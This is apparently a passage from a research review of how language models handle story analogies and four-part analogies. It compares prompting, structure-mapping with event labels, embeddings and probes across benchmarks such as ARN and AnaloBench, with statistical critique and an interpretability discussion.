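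Khojasteh and colleagues tested the point more directly by varying the input and the instruction. They gave the models whole stories, stories split into sentences, or event phrases. For both story formats, they asked for the high-level message, as in ARN. For event phrases, they tried both the message instruction and the mapping instruction. The table below lists the scores they quote beside those of the baseline prompts. A dash marks a combination whose score they show only in a chart.

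| Model, reply and test (% correct) | Message, from full text | Message, from event phrases | Mapping, from event phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, number only, near analogies | 88 | – | 52 |
| Qwen, number only, far analogies | 47 | – | 52 |
| Qwen, written reasoning, near analogies | 88 (whole), 87 (sentences) | – | 79 |
| Qwen, number only, StoryAnalogy-MCQ | 44 | 38 | 37 |
| Llama, number only, far analogies | 50 | 52 | 42 |
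| Llama, written reasoning, StoryAnalogy-MCQ | 39 (whole), 34 (sentences) | – | 28 |

The biggest change is Qwen's drop from 88% to 52% on near analogies. Khojasteh and colleagues attribute this to asking for a mapping instead of a message. But the 88% is for stories split into sentences and the 52% is for event phrases, so the input appears to have changed along with the instruction.

Two rows show the effects of input and instruction separately. On StoryAnalogy-MCQ, Qwen lost six points when event phrases replaced the text and one more when the instruction changed. On far analogies, Llama gained two points when the input changed and lost ten when the instruction changed. Neither change always had the larger effect, and the six-point and two-point differences are small enough to be partly chance.

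On near analogies, written reasoning made no difference to Qwen's score under the message instruction, with 88% for a bare number and 87% for a reasoned answer when the input was sentences. Under the mapping instruction, it raised the score from 52% to 79%. This 27-point gain therefore mostly made up for the drop caused by the harder instruction. An 8-billion-parameter model probably can't match two lists of events against a third without writing anything down. With written reasoning it does so passably, though still worse than when it compares morals.

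Khojasteh and colleagues take these results as further evidence that inferring a message is not analogical reasoning, and suggest that models may infer messages through learned shortcuts. The scores can't show that the models use shortcuts, because a model can also state a moral correctly through sound reasoning.

They also conclude that the models are inconsistent, which one of their examples shows better than the averages do. Qwen judged the same candidate twice, once from the full story and once from event phrases, and both responses described the candidate as the opposite of the base. It rejected the candidate for that reason when given the full story, but accepted it when given the event phrases, on the grounds that the structure was the same although the endings were opposite.

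Either verdict is defensible, since ARN counts some opposites as analogous, but Qwen's verdict changed with the input format, which should not have affected it. Accuracy figures can hide such changes, because a wrong answer that becomes right cancels a right answer that becomes wrong. The share of items on which a model switched its answer would measure consistency better, but Khojasteh and colleagues do not report it.

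### The 18 story sets from psychology

Inani and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran four models 100 times each on the 18 story sets from 1993, in which the two candidate answers differ mainly in their causal relations. They listed the right answer first in half of the runs.

The researchers used two prompts. With the plain prompt, the model chose a story. With the enhanced prompt, the model first received all three stories and wrote hints that a language model could use to judge them as people do. The researchers then added the hints to the plain prompt and asked again.

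| Method | Plain prompt | Enhanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Closest embedding (BERT, 2018) | 78% | – |
| People | 84.7% | – |

Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scored 20 points higher than its 8-billion version on the plain prompt and matched people. More surprisingly, comparing one BERT embedding per story beat both small models under either prompt. Its 78% is 14 of 18 sets, only about two more than Llama-3.1-8B got right on the plain prompt. Still, the result suggests that a prompted model doesn't always improve on a plain similarity score.

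BERT may have done well because of the wording. In the set about the teacher and the principal, the base contains the phrase "decided to take revenge" and the true analogy contains "decided to get revenge", but the false analogy doesn't contain the word "revenge". The psychologists intended the two candidates to differ in causal structure, but they also differ in vocabulary.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell paraphrased the right answers to make them less like the base story. Inani and colleagues report that GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, while people's fell from 78% to 70%. Both GPT-4 and people therefore owed some of their success on the original stories to shared wording.

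Lewis and Mitchell also gave GPT-4 each problem with the answer choices in both orders. It chose correctly 89% of the time when the right answer came first and 61% when it came second, a gap of five stories out of 18. People showed no preference for the first answer. Two later versions of GPT-4 did no better overall than the June 2023 version whose results they reported.

This order effect matters for the enhanced prompt because, in the template that Inani and colleagues print, the true analogy is Story A in the step that produces the hints. They balanced the order in the final question, but if they did not also balance it in the hint step, a preference for the first story could have improved the hints. In the only set of hints they print, written for the teacher's story, GPT links the sailor's revenge in Story A to the captain's unfairness and says that the events in Story B seem out of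 order, which nearly gives away the answer. The enhanced prompt is in effect chain-of-thought in two calls, and its gain of 4 to 9 points is what one would expect if writing out causes helped the models notice them.

Inani and colleagues also tested whether the problems that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Of eight tests, only the one of GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt showed a significant correlation (0.53). The models did much worse than people on four of the problems. In one of them, a mockingbird sings for a squirrel, hoping for food, and the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In the true analogy, a man brings his mother a gift, hoping for a loan, and she refuses because the gift is junk. The false analogy changes only the reason for her refusal, which is that he has been wasting his time while she worked.

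The models may also have seen the stories in training, since the 1993 study is well known. Inani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may explain part of the larger models' advantage.

Combs, Bihl and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, found lower scores on two older collections of stories from psychology. GPT-4 scored highest on one, with 70%. GPT-4o scored highest on the other, with 46.4%, and some models did worse than guessing on that collection. The models gave too much weight to shared characters and settings and too little to higher-order relations, which agrees with the ARN results.

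### Longer stories and larger pools

In *AnaloBench*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could still find an analogy when the stories were longer or there were more candidates. Four of the researchers were given sentences and wrote analogous ones on different topics, working in three random words each time to encourage unusual ideas. "You can't pour from an empty cup", for example, goes with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". This gave 340 sentences in 47 groups, and any two sentences in a group count as analogous. GPT-4 then expanded every sentence into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences.

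In the main test, a model chose the best analogy from four options. The three wrong options came from other groups, so they resembled the base only by chance. In this report's terms, every question had a far analogy and far distractors.

| Model (% correct, guessing 25%) | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 46.4 | 30.8 |
| Claude 2 | 68.2 | 30.2 | 25.9 |
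| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | 71.8 | 51.2 | 31.5 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters | 50.0 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| People | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

GPT-4 scored 89.1% on single sentences, choosing from four options, but only 57.1% on ARN's far analogies with far distractors, where it chose from two. Part of the reason must be ARN's selection of the most distant analogies. Another is that a single sentence such as the one about the empty cup is nearly a proverb already, so a model has little to strip away before comparing it with another. The same analogy in a 30-sentence story comes with names, places and incidents that the model has to recognize as irrelevant. YARN's abstractions are supposed to remove these details.

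Larger models did better on single sentences but hardly better on the longest stories, where Tulu 2 gained less than four points between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues conclude that scaling helps little with long analogies. That was fair for open models in 2024, but GPT-4 was a large exception in the same table. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 had benefited from reading stories it had expanded itself. It scored about the same on stories expanded by Claude, at 69.7% and 57.6%.

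The comparison with people is less reliable. Three annotators answered 50 questions at each of the two shorter lengths and 30 at the longest, settling disagreements by discussion. Their score of 73.3% on the longest stories is 22 questions out of 30, with a margin of error of about 16 points. *AnaloBench* gives a gap of 28.8 points between GPT-4 and people at that length in its introduction, but the scores in its results table are only 12.6 points apart. On the questions that people answered correctly, GPT-4 scored 22.7% for the longest stories, or five out of 22, which is hard to reconcile with its 60.7% on the whole set. The annotators said they found 30 sentences easier than 10 because the extra details helped them tell the stories apart.

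In a harder test, Ye and colleagues gave two models a pool of 200 stories and asked for the ten most analogous to a given one. They scored the lists by mean average precision. A fixed list of arbitrary stories scored 0.02. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with single sentences, 0.14 with 10-sentence stories and 0.11 with 30-sentence stories. Claude 2 never scored above 0.06.

These low scores are weak evidence about analogical reasoning itself. With the longest stories, the models had to process a pool of about 110,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) before they could compare any stories. The prompt also illustrated the answer format with the numbers 1 to 10, and on the harder versions the models tended to return that same list. Ye and colleagues used Tulu 2 to try to separate the effect of story length from that of total prompt length, but the result was inconclusive.

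GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82 when McGovern and colleagues had them rank 20 ARN stories, which suggests that newer models handle a smaller pool well, but those stories are short and the pool is a tenth of the size. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, write ten analogies for each of the 340 AnaloBench sentences. This tests whether a model can invent analogies rather than pick one out of a long list.

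## Direct comparisons on near and far analogies

Khojasteh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two methods. They gave the prompted model and the mapping algorithm the same event phrases, which the same 8-billion-parameter model had extracted, so only the matching step differed. The last column of the table averages the two ARN columns, which cover 548 items each.

| Model and method (% correct) | StoryAnalogy-MCQ | ARN near | ARN far | ARN overall |
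|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen, prompted, number only | 37 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Qwen, prompted, written reasoning | 41 | 79 | 42 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, mapping raw event phrases | 17 | 67 | 24 | 45.5 |
| Qwen, mapping conceptual labels | 41 | 67 | 46 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, mapping conceptual labels with evaluative constraint | 46 | 63 | 47 | 55 |
| Qwen, mapping stage labels | 29 | 69 | 40 | 54.5 |
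| Qwen, mapping stage labels with narrative arc constraint | 30 | 62 | 45 | 53.5 |
| Llama, prompted, number only | 23 | 76 | 42 | 59 |
| Llama, prompted, written reasoning | 28 | 75 | 41 | 58 |
| Llama, mapping raw event phrases | 16 | 66 | 20 | 43 |
| Llama, mapping conceptual labels | 42 | 64 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama, mapping conceptual labels with evaluative constraint | 45 | 62 | 45 | 53.5 |
| Llama, mapping stage labels | 24 | 73 | 36 | 54.5 |
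| Llama, mapping stage labels with narrative arc constraint | 27 | 65 | 43 | 54 |

### Mapping with and without labels

Mapping raw event phrases does worse than guessing except on near analogies. On StoryAnalogy-MCQ it got about 60 of the 360 questions right, while guessing would get 90. Each question includes a distractor with nouns similar to the base's, and embedding similarity probably leads the method to choose it.

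Raw mapping was right on two-thirds of ARN's near analogies and less than a quarter of its far ones, so it was mostly following surface similarity. The gap was wider for the whole-story embeddings that Sourati and colleagues tested, which scored 78% on near analogies and 7% on far ones, partly because of how the team chose the far analogies. Over all of ARN, whole-story embeddings score 43%, about the same as raw mapping, so splitting the stories into events and pairing the events one to one did little, by itself, to find the right story.

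Replacing the event phrases with conceptual labels raised the score on far analogies from 24% to 46% for Qwen and from 20% to 46% for Llama, but hardly changed the scores on near analogies. The labels probably carry some information about which stories are analogous, because removing surface detail alone should have lowered the near scores toward 50% while raising the far scores toward 50%.

The kind of label mattered less, because most changes that raised scores on one half of ARN lowered them about as much on the other. Stage labels gave the best mapping scores on near analogies but the worst of any label on far ones. Adding narrative arc labels as a constraint lowered scores by 7 or 8 points on near analogies and raised them by 5 or 7 on far ones.

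Evaluative labels, which record whether an event is good or bad for the protagonist, raised the StoryAnalogy-MCQ score by 3 to 5 points but slightly lowered the ARN average. Khojasteh and colleagues did not expect the drop, since many ARN items depend on whether things turn out well or badly. They found elsewhere that the models often misjudged an event's role and that some correct ARN answers end in the opposite way to the base story, and these weaknesses may explain the drop.

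### The advantage on far analogies

Khojasteh and colleagues conclude that mapping is worse than prompting on near analogies and better on far ones. On far analogies with Llama, the best mapping scored 46% and the best prompt scored 42%. With Qwen, mapping scored 47%, above the 42% for prompting with written reasoning but below the 52% for prompting with a number-only reply. Qwen also scored 52% on near analogies with the number-only prompt, so those answers were probably guesses.

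The four-point gap for Llama could easily be chance. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the test on new items of the same kind. For the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n separate items, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 548 far items, this gives

√( 0.46 × 0.54/548 + 0.42 × 0.58/548 ) = √0.0009 ≈ 0.030

The gap of 0.04 is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two, which here would require a gap of six points, or 33 items. Qwen's five-point lead over written reasoning and its five-point deficit against the number-only prompt are each 1.7 standard errors.

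Both methods answered the same 548 items, but this calculation treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. A paired test such as McNemar's would be right, since it uses only the items that one method got right and the other got wrong. Llama's gap is 22 items. If the methods disagreed on only 100 items, the split would be 61 to 39, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100. If they disagreed on 270, as two unrelated methods with these scores would, the split would be 146 to 124, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Khojasteh and colleagues report accuracies but not the number of disagreements, so the paired test would require rerunning their code.

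The true uncertainty is probably larger. ARN has 1,096 items with three stories each, but McGovern and colleagues count only 1,315 different stories in it, so many items share a story and their results are not independent. The comparison also sets the best of four mapping setups with labels against the best of two prompts, which gives mapping more chances of a lucky score.

Even if the gap is real, both scores are below the 50% expected from chance, as is every mapping score on far analogies in the table. Llama's prompted answers followed surface similarity more often than not (42% correct), and mapping did so slightly less often (46% correct). Switching from prompting to mapping also lowered Llama's score on near analogies by 12 points. Over all of ARN, the best prompt beat the best mapping by four points for both models, 60.5% to 56.5% for Qwen and 59% to 55% for Llama. These gaps are just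 under two standard errors, so they are also uncertain.

Some other prompts scored higher than those in the table. When the instruction asked for each story's message instead of an event-by-event comparison, Llama scored 50% on far analogies from whole stories, four points above its best mapping. Qwen, reading the stories as sentences and replying with only a number, scored 88% on near analogies and 47% on far ones. Its far score matches that of its best mapping, and its 67.5% average over ARN is 11 points above the best mapping, a gap of more than five standard errors.

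Khojasteh and colleagues would object that finding a shared message is not analogical reasoning. Their objection affects what the 67.5% result implies about the model's abilities, but both methods are scored against the same ARN answer key. Asking an 8-billion-parameter model about the message works better than mapping for picking the right ARN story.

### The gain on very short stories

Structural mapping has its clearest advantage on StoryAnalogy-MCQ with Llama, where it scored 45% and the best event-mapping prompt scored 28%. The difference is about 61 questions out of 360, or 4.8 standard errors. For Qwen, the gain from 41% to 46% is only 1.4 standard errors.

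Part of Llama's gain depends on the prompt. When Llama read whole stories, looked for the message and reasoned in writing, it scored 39%, six points (about 1.6 standard errors) below its mapping score. Qwen scored 44% when told to look for the message without written reasoning, two points below its mapping score. Mapping therefore helped a model that handled lists of events badly, but its advantage over the same model reading ordinary text is small and uncertain.

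All these scores are far below the 85.7% that people reach. With mapping, two open models small enough to run on a single graphics card matched ChatGPT's 2023 score of 44.2%.

Mapping may do relatively well here because a language model wrote many of the right answers to parallel the base, so each event tends to have one counterpart in the same position. Some of ARN's right answers lack such counterparts.

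### Which part of YARN earns the gain

Khojasteh and colleagues also varied the conceptual labels. They tried first-round labels and the more general second-round ones, each with or without the modifier, and report these best scores for three of ARN's partitions:

| Analogy and distractor | Best for Qwen | Best for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Near analogy, far distractor | 78%, first-round labels with modifier | 75%, first-round labels with modifier |
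| Far analogy, far distractor | 56%, first-round roots only | 58%, second-round labels with modifier |
| Far analogy, near distractor | 41%, second-round roots only | 42%, second-round roots only |

More general labels helped most on far analogies with near distractors, where surface similarity was most misleading. Qwen's first-round roots scored 46% on all far analogies and 56% on those with far distractors, which implies about 34% on those with near distractors. Generalizing the labels a second time raised the near-distractor score to 41%, compared with 29% for GPT-4 prompted directly.

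A user could not reproduce the table's scores with a single setup, because the best label depends on the kind of analogy, and users rarely know in advance whether the analogy they are looking for will be near or far. No version of the conceptual labels reached 50% on far analogies with near distractors.

One other setup beat guessing in all four partitions. It uses the second round of stage labels, which reduces each story to a single phrase. Khojasteh and colleagues then compared the phrases by cosine similarity, with a prompt that asked only for a number, and with one that asked for written reasoning. All three methods beat guessing in every partition for Qwen, but only written reasoning did for Llama.

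With one phrase per story, there are no separate parts to map, so "mapping" here means measuring the cosine similarity of two phrases. The whole-story baseline also compares one embedding per story, and it scored 1% in the hardest partition. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the two baselines use different embedding models and the far analogies were chosen to make one of them fail. Still, the main difference is the text being embedded, and a language model wrote the phrases.

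The single phrase sums up the whole story in general terms, so it is also a rough guess at the story's proverb, which defines the right answer in ARN. The setup may therefore work for the same reason that asking for the message works. The best evidence that YARN can handle far analogies comes from a version that compares summaries rather than structures.

The mapping algorithm may still contribute elsewhere. With the algorithm unchanged, replacing raw phrases with conceptual labels improved scores on far analogies by 22 to 26 points. An experiment that kept the labels and removed the algorithm would test the algorithm's contribution, for example by joining each story's labels into one text and comparing the stories by a single embedding each. If that scored about as well as YARN, pairing events would be unnecessary. Khojasteh and colleagues report no such test for conceptual labels, so it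 is unclear how much of the 45% to 46% on StoryAnalogy-MCQ comes from the pairing.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on story similarity. Human annotators chose which of two Wikipedia plot summaries was more similar to a third. In one track, systems could compare the summaries directly. In the other, they had to embed each summary without knowing what it would be compared with, and the summary whose embedding was closer to the third's counted as the system's answer.

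| System (guessing scores 50%) | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best direct comparison | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 67.0% |
| Best embedding system | 72.0% |
| e5 embeddings of the summaries | 66.75% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings of the summaries | 58.5% |

The best embedding system had a language model describe each story's course of action, then embedded only that description, without pairing events. This is the same idea as YARN's labels, but with one text per story. The embedding model that YARN uses is the weakest system in the table, more than eight points behind e5 on the same summaries, so a better embedding model alone might improve YARN.

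The best system that compared the stories directly scored six points higher than the best embedding system. Each track had its own 400 test items, so the simple standard-error formula applies, and the gap is about two standard errors. Hatzel and colleagues note that systems that read two texts together usually beat systems that represent each text separately. A system that processes both stories together can select the details that matter for that comparison, while an embedding has to serve every comparison. YARN has the same limitation as embeddings, since it labels each story without using the other.

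The competition measured similarity, which is broader than analogy. Annotators marked which aspects contributed to each decision, choosing the abstract theme in 98.6% of cases, the course of action in 69.5% and the outcome in 42.4%. They agreed poorly on which aspects mattered, but based on these percentages, people also seem to rely heavily on something like a story's message when they compare stories.

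### Ranking the same stories

The experiments with YARN used only small models. McGovern and colleagues tested small and large models on ARN's stories, but without a mapping algorithm. Their ranking test counted a candidate as correct if it had the same proverb as the base story, and the pool mixed near and far analogies with near and far distractors.

Their main measure is mean average precision. To compute average precision for one ranking, one goes down the list and stops at each right answer. At each stop, one notes what share of the stories so far are right, and then averages those shares. If there are R right answers and the first is at rank n₁, the second at rank n₂ and so on, then

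average precision = (1/R) × (1/n₁ + 2/n₂ + … + R/n_R)

If the right answers for a base story are at ranks 1, 3 and 10, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/10)/3, or about 0.66. The mean average precision is the mean of these values over all base stories.

Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that random rankings of short lists have a higher average precision than the share of right answers in the pool, which is a common estimate of their score. With two right answers among five candidates, the share is 0.40, but the average over all ten possible arrangements is 0.593. By his method, a random ranking of 20 candidates scores 0.27 on average with three right answers, 0.31 with four, 0.35 with five and 0.40 with six.

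McGovern and colleagues tested the model with prompts and with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) to see what information they contain. For the prompts, they gave the model 20 candidates in random order and had it score each from 0 to 10, with reasons for its top three. For the probes, they averaged each story's activations into one list of numbers. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which needs no training, and also trained a linear model and a small neural network to rank right answers above wrong ones.

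| Method | Mean average precision | Mean reciprocal rank | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.818 | 0.913 | 0.892 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.349 | 0.449 | 0.494 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.451 |
| Llama 1B activations, cosine similarity | 0.324 | 0.431 | – |
| Llama 1B activations, linear probe | 0.347 | 0.454 | – |
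| Llama 1B activations, neural network probe | 0.351 | 0.462 | – |

Mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer, averaged over base stories. Pairwise accuracy is how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one, so random rankings score 0.50 regardless of how many right answers there are.

McGovern and colleagues call the Llama results moderate and conclude that the models encode narrative analogy only weakly, but the scores may reflect no ability at all. The prompted Llama models have pairwise accuracies of 0.49 and 0.45, which are no better than random, so their mean average precision of 0.35 is probably about the chance level too. Readers can't calculate that level directly because the paper leaves the numbers of right and wrong answers per pool as the placeholders "X" and "Y". If each pool had five right answers among 20, random rankings would have a mean average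 precision of 0.35 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.47, close to the smaller Llama's 0.45.

The chance level for the probes is less clear, because the paper specifies a pool of 20 only for the prompts. The trained probes beat plain cosine similarity by 0.02 to 0.03, a small gain but larger than the variation between test runs. However, a separate column gives the probes an accuracy of 0.21 to 0.28. If this is pairwise accuracy, the paper's stated measure for its ranking tasks, the probes did much worse than random rankings. Neither result supports a confident claim that the activations hold information about which stories share a proverb.

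Each layer of the network alone gave about the same result as all layers combined, 0.33 to 0.35. McGovern and colleagues take this to mean that information about analogy is spread evenly through the network, but the results would also be similar if every layer scored near chance.

A second task gave very different results. In 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, the systems had to find phrases that mirrored a given phrase in form and meaning. Probes on the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91. The researchers argue that small models can contain knowledge that prompting does not bring out. But ranking phrases only by their distance from the given phrase scored 0.98, because mirrored phrases are usually close together. The probes may therefore have detected position rather than rhetoric. Distance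 doesn't help with ARN, where every story is a separate text.

The large models' results on the stories are much more convincing. The models nearly always ranked a right answer at or near the top, and a right answer outranked a wrong one 89% of the time. Simple overlap in wording is unlikely to explain this. McGovern and colleagues scored 446 pairs of ARN stories with eight measures of similarity in vocabulary, grammar and meaning that didn't use a large language model, and the scores had similar distributions for analogous and other pairs.

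### What carries over between the two studies

Mean average precision and accuracy are on different scales, so Llama's 0.35 in one study cannot be compared directly with its 42% in the other. Pairwise accuracy is easier to compare with ARN's two-choice accuracy, because both measure how often a system prefers a right story to a wrong one, and guessing scores 50% on each. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 score 89% on pairwise accuracy. In YARN's experiments, the best mapping scored 56.5% across ARN, and the best message prompt with reported scores reached 67.5%.

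The tests still differ in several ways. McGovern and colleagues removed a third of the stories for poor grammar, and their models had to judge 20 candidates at once instead of two. The ranking format did not make the task easier for small models, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 45% on it and 58% to 59% on YARN's two-choice prompts. Such differences can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between large and small models, but they make its exact size unreliable.

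The ranking scores also don't separate near analogies from far ones. If half the right answers were near analogies and the large models ranked all of those correctly, they would still have to prefer far analogies to wrong stories 78% of the time to score 89% overall. GPT-4 scored 57% and 29% in the two far partitions in 2024, so the newer models have probably improved a lot on far analogies. This estimate depends on the share of right answers that are near analogies, which the paper does not report.

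Neither study had a large model write the labels for a mapping algorithm. Such a test would show whether YARN's low scores come from poor labels or from the algorithm. Larger models would probably make fewer of the labeling mistakes that Khojasteh and colleagues describe, but the scoring formula still could not match stories that make the same point through opposite events.

Inani and colleagues made the closest existing comparison across model sizes, using 18 story sets from psychology. Picking the story with the closer embedding scored between the small and the large prompted models. The large models led by only about one story set, and the embedding method did no mapping. Still, the result fits the pattern in ARN, where a simple algorithm can compete with an 8-billion-parameter model but looks much weaker than a large one.

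GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, so current models would probably score higher. In pilot tests of judging story similarity, people beat commercial models by only a small margin, so Hatzel and colleagues made their test harder by keeping only the items on which two language models disagreed. Even on those items, the winning system's accuracy of 78.0% matched their estimate for a single annotator.

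Far analogies outside stories may remain harder. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) report that people still outperform a range of language models on 200 puzzles in which colored grids stand for real things, such as ice melting in hot water. Solving the puzzles also requires working out a rule from examples and drawing the resulting grid, so a model could find the analogy and still fail.

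## Whether language models build a mapping internally

A correct answer does not show how a model reached it. GPT-5.2 may rank ARN's stories well because it matches the parts of one story with the parts of another, but it could also summarize each story separately and compare the summaries. Outside researchers can't read or change the activations of commercial models, but they can do both with open ones. Their experiments, on models with at most 72 billion parameters, bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model encodes relations, such as who wrote what; that it uses them to produce its answer; and that it aligns many relations as a system, so that all the matched pairs are consistent with one another. A mapping in Gentner's sense requires all three.

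### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Two networks can score equally well on a pattern task even if only one of them relies on the pattern. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks of under 100 million parameters to complete short sequences. Each prompt contained a three-token example that followed an ABA or ABB rule, then the first two tokens of a new example. For instance, the answer to "cup tree tree, lamp road" would be "road".

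To test whether a network relied on the rule, researchers averaged its activations at the example's third token, once over ABA prompts and once over ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average from the activations in a new prompt and added the other, leaving the words unchanged. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched to the one the opposite rule would give.

In one series of experiments, some tokens appeared only as A or only as B during training. When every token was restricted in this way, networks could solve the task by learning which tokens were As. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near its ceiling, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, these networks failed when Li and Webb used the A tokens as Bs and the B tokens as As.

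More varied training data raised the flip rate. With 100 tokens, networks that had just reached 95% accuracy had a flip rate of 5% after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. The design of the network mattered much less. Even one without attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a language model, reached 100%. Large language models train on far more varied text than this, so some of them may well have learned rules of this kind, but their accuracy on a single test can't show whether they have.

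### Where a relation sits in the activations

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on four-part analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which a model should complete with "George Orwell". They kept an analogy only if the model could name both authors when asked directly and could not complete the analogy without the first pair. Qwen got 57% of the remaining analogies right, Llama 47% and Gemma 43%, so the models often failed even when they could recall the facts they needed.

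The researchers then took 500 cases that each model got right and 500 that it got wrong, and blocked the last token from drawing on earlier ones, a few layers at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer, so by that depth the activations at "Jane Austen" probably contained the information the model needed from the first pair. In the wrong cases, blocking the word "as" in the early and middle layers also changed the output a good deal.

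To see what these activations contained, Lee and colleagues copied them into another prompt that led the same model to describe them. The prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to", followed by the copied activation. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as encoded. When the model had answered incorrectly, facts about the entities were about as easy to recover as when it had answered correctly, but the relation was much harder to recover.

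This method probably overstates how much information the activations contain. The prompt names the other member of the pair, and for the third entity it names the right answer. A model that receives the activation for *Don Quixote* and the name Miguel de Cervantes can infer "author of" even if the activation doesn't contain that relation. The difference between right and wrong cases is more convincing because the prompts were the same for both. However, it could also arise if the wrong cases involved harder pairs.

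A relation might also be encoded differently depending on how the question is asked. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their prompts gave solved examples of a relation, such as a word and its opposite, in English, in another language or as multiple-choice questions. They looked for attention heads, the units in each layer that carry out attention, whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of the outputs of the three heads that did this best a concept vector.

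Concept vectors for the same relation had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice. They often encoded the correct relation even when the model answered wrongly, so encoding a relation is not enough for the model to answer correctly.

The method found no such vector for "next" or "previous". The best head's outputs had a correlation of only 0.16 with these two concepts, compared with 0.75 for relations between words. The larger model still got 98% on familiar lists such as the days of the week, but it did badly on letter strings from a reordered alphabet. The researchers looked only for linear representations and may have missed others. Still, order also matters in stories, such as those about the sailor and the captain.

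### Whether the answer depends on the relation

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair wrong answers for the relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of". They first replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy the model had got right. Where this failed, they copied the activations of the second entity, such as "Jane Austen", into the word "as".

| Share of wrong answers corrected | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
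|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching "as", among those still wrong | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The results with the new first pairs suggest that about a third of the failures came from not extracting the relation. In the cases that patching corrected, the network had apparently formed the relation but had not passed it to the part that produces the answer. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation but can apply it easily once they have it.

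The patching figures are probably too high. The researchers tried every combination of source and destination layer and reported the best one. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 combinations, so some of the gain could be luck. They also don't describe a control that copies in an unrelated activation, which would show how often any disturbance corrects a wrong answer.

The strongest evidence that models use abstract relations comes from simpler material. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB rule made of random tokens, followed by an unfinished third. The model completed 95% of them correctly. The researchers found three groups of attention heads, each at a different depth:

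- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work out which role a token plays, A or B, by comparing it with the other tokens in its example.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next.
- In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills that role in the unfinished example.

To find the heads that track roles, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same token plays different roles. In "iac ilege iac", the last token is an A, while in "ilege iac iac" it is a B. If copying a head's output from one prompt into the other pushes the model toward the other rule's answer, the head must carry information about the role. Switching off the most influential heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of the model's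 heads to get the same effect. A classifier trained to recognise the rule from these heads' outputs was still right more than 98% of the time on tokens it had never seen.

The same three stages appeared in 12 other models, though the evidence was weak for the old GPT-2 family, which also did badly on the task. They also appeared in letter-string analogies and in word analogies built on opposites or synonyms. But different kinds of word analogy often relied on different heads, so they shared a general procedure more than a single set of heads.

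Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that these stages already work before a model becomes accurate. With one solved example, accuracy was 17%, but copying in activations from prompts with more examples raised it to 88%. A model can therefore have the mechanism for applying a rule and still mostly fail to apply it.

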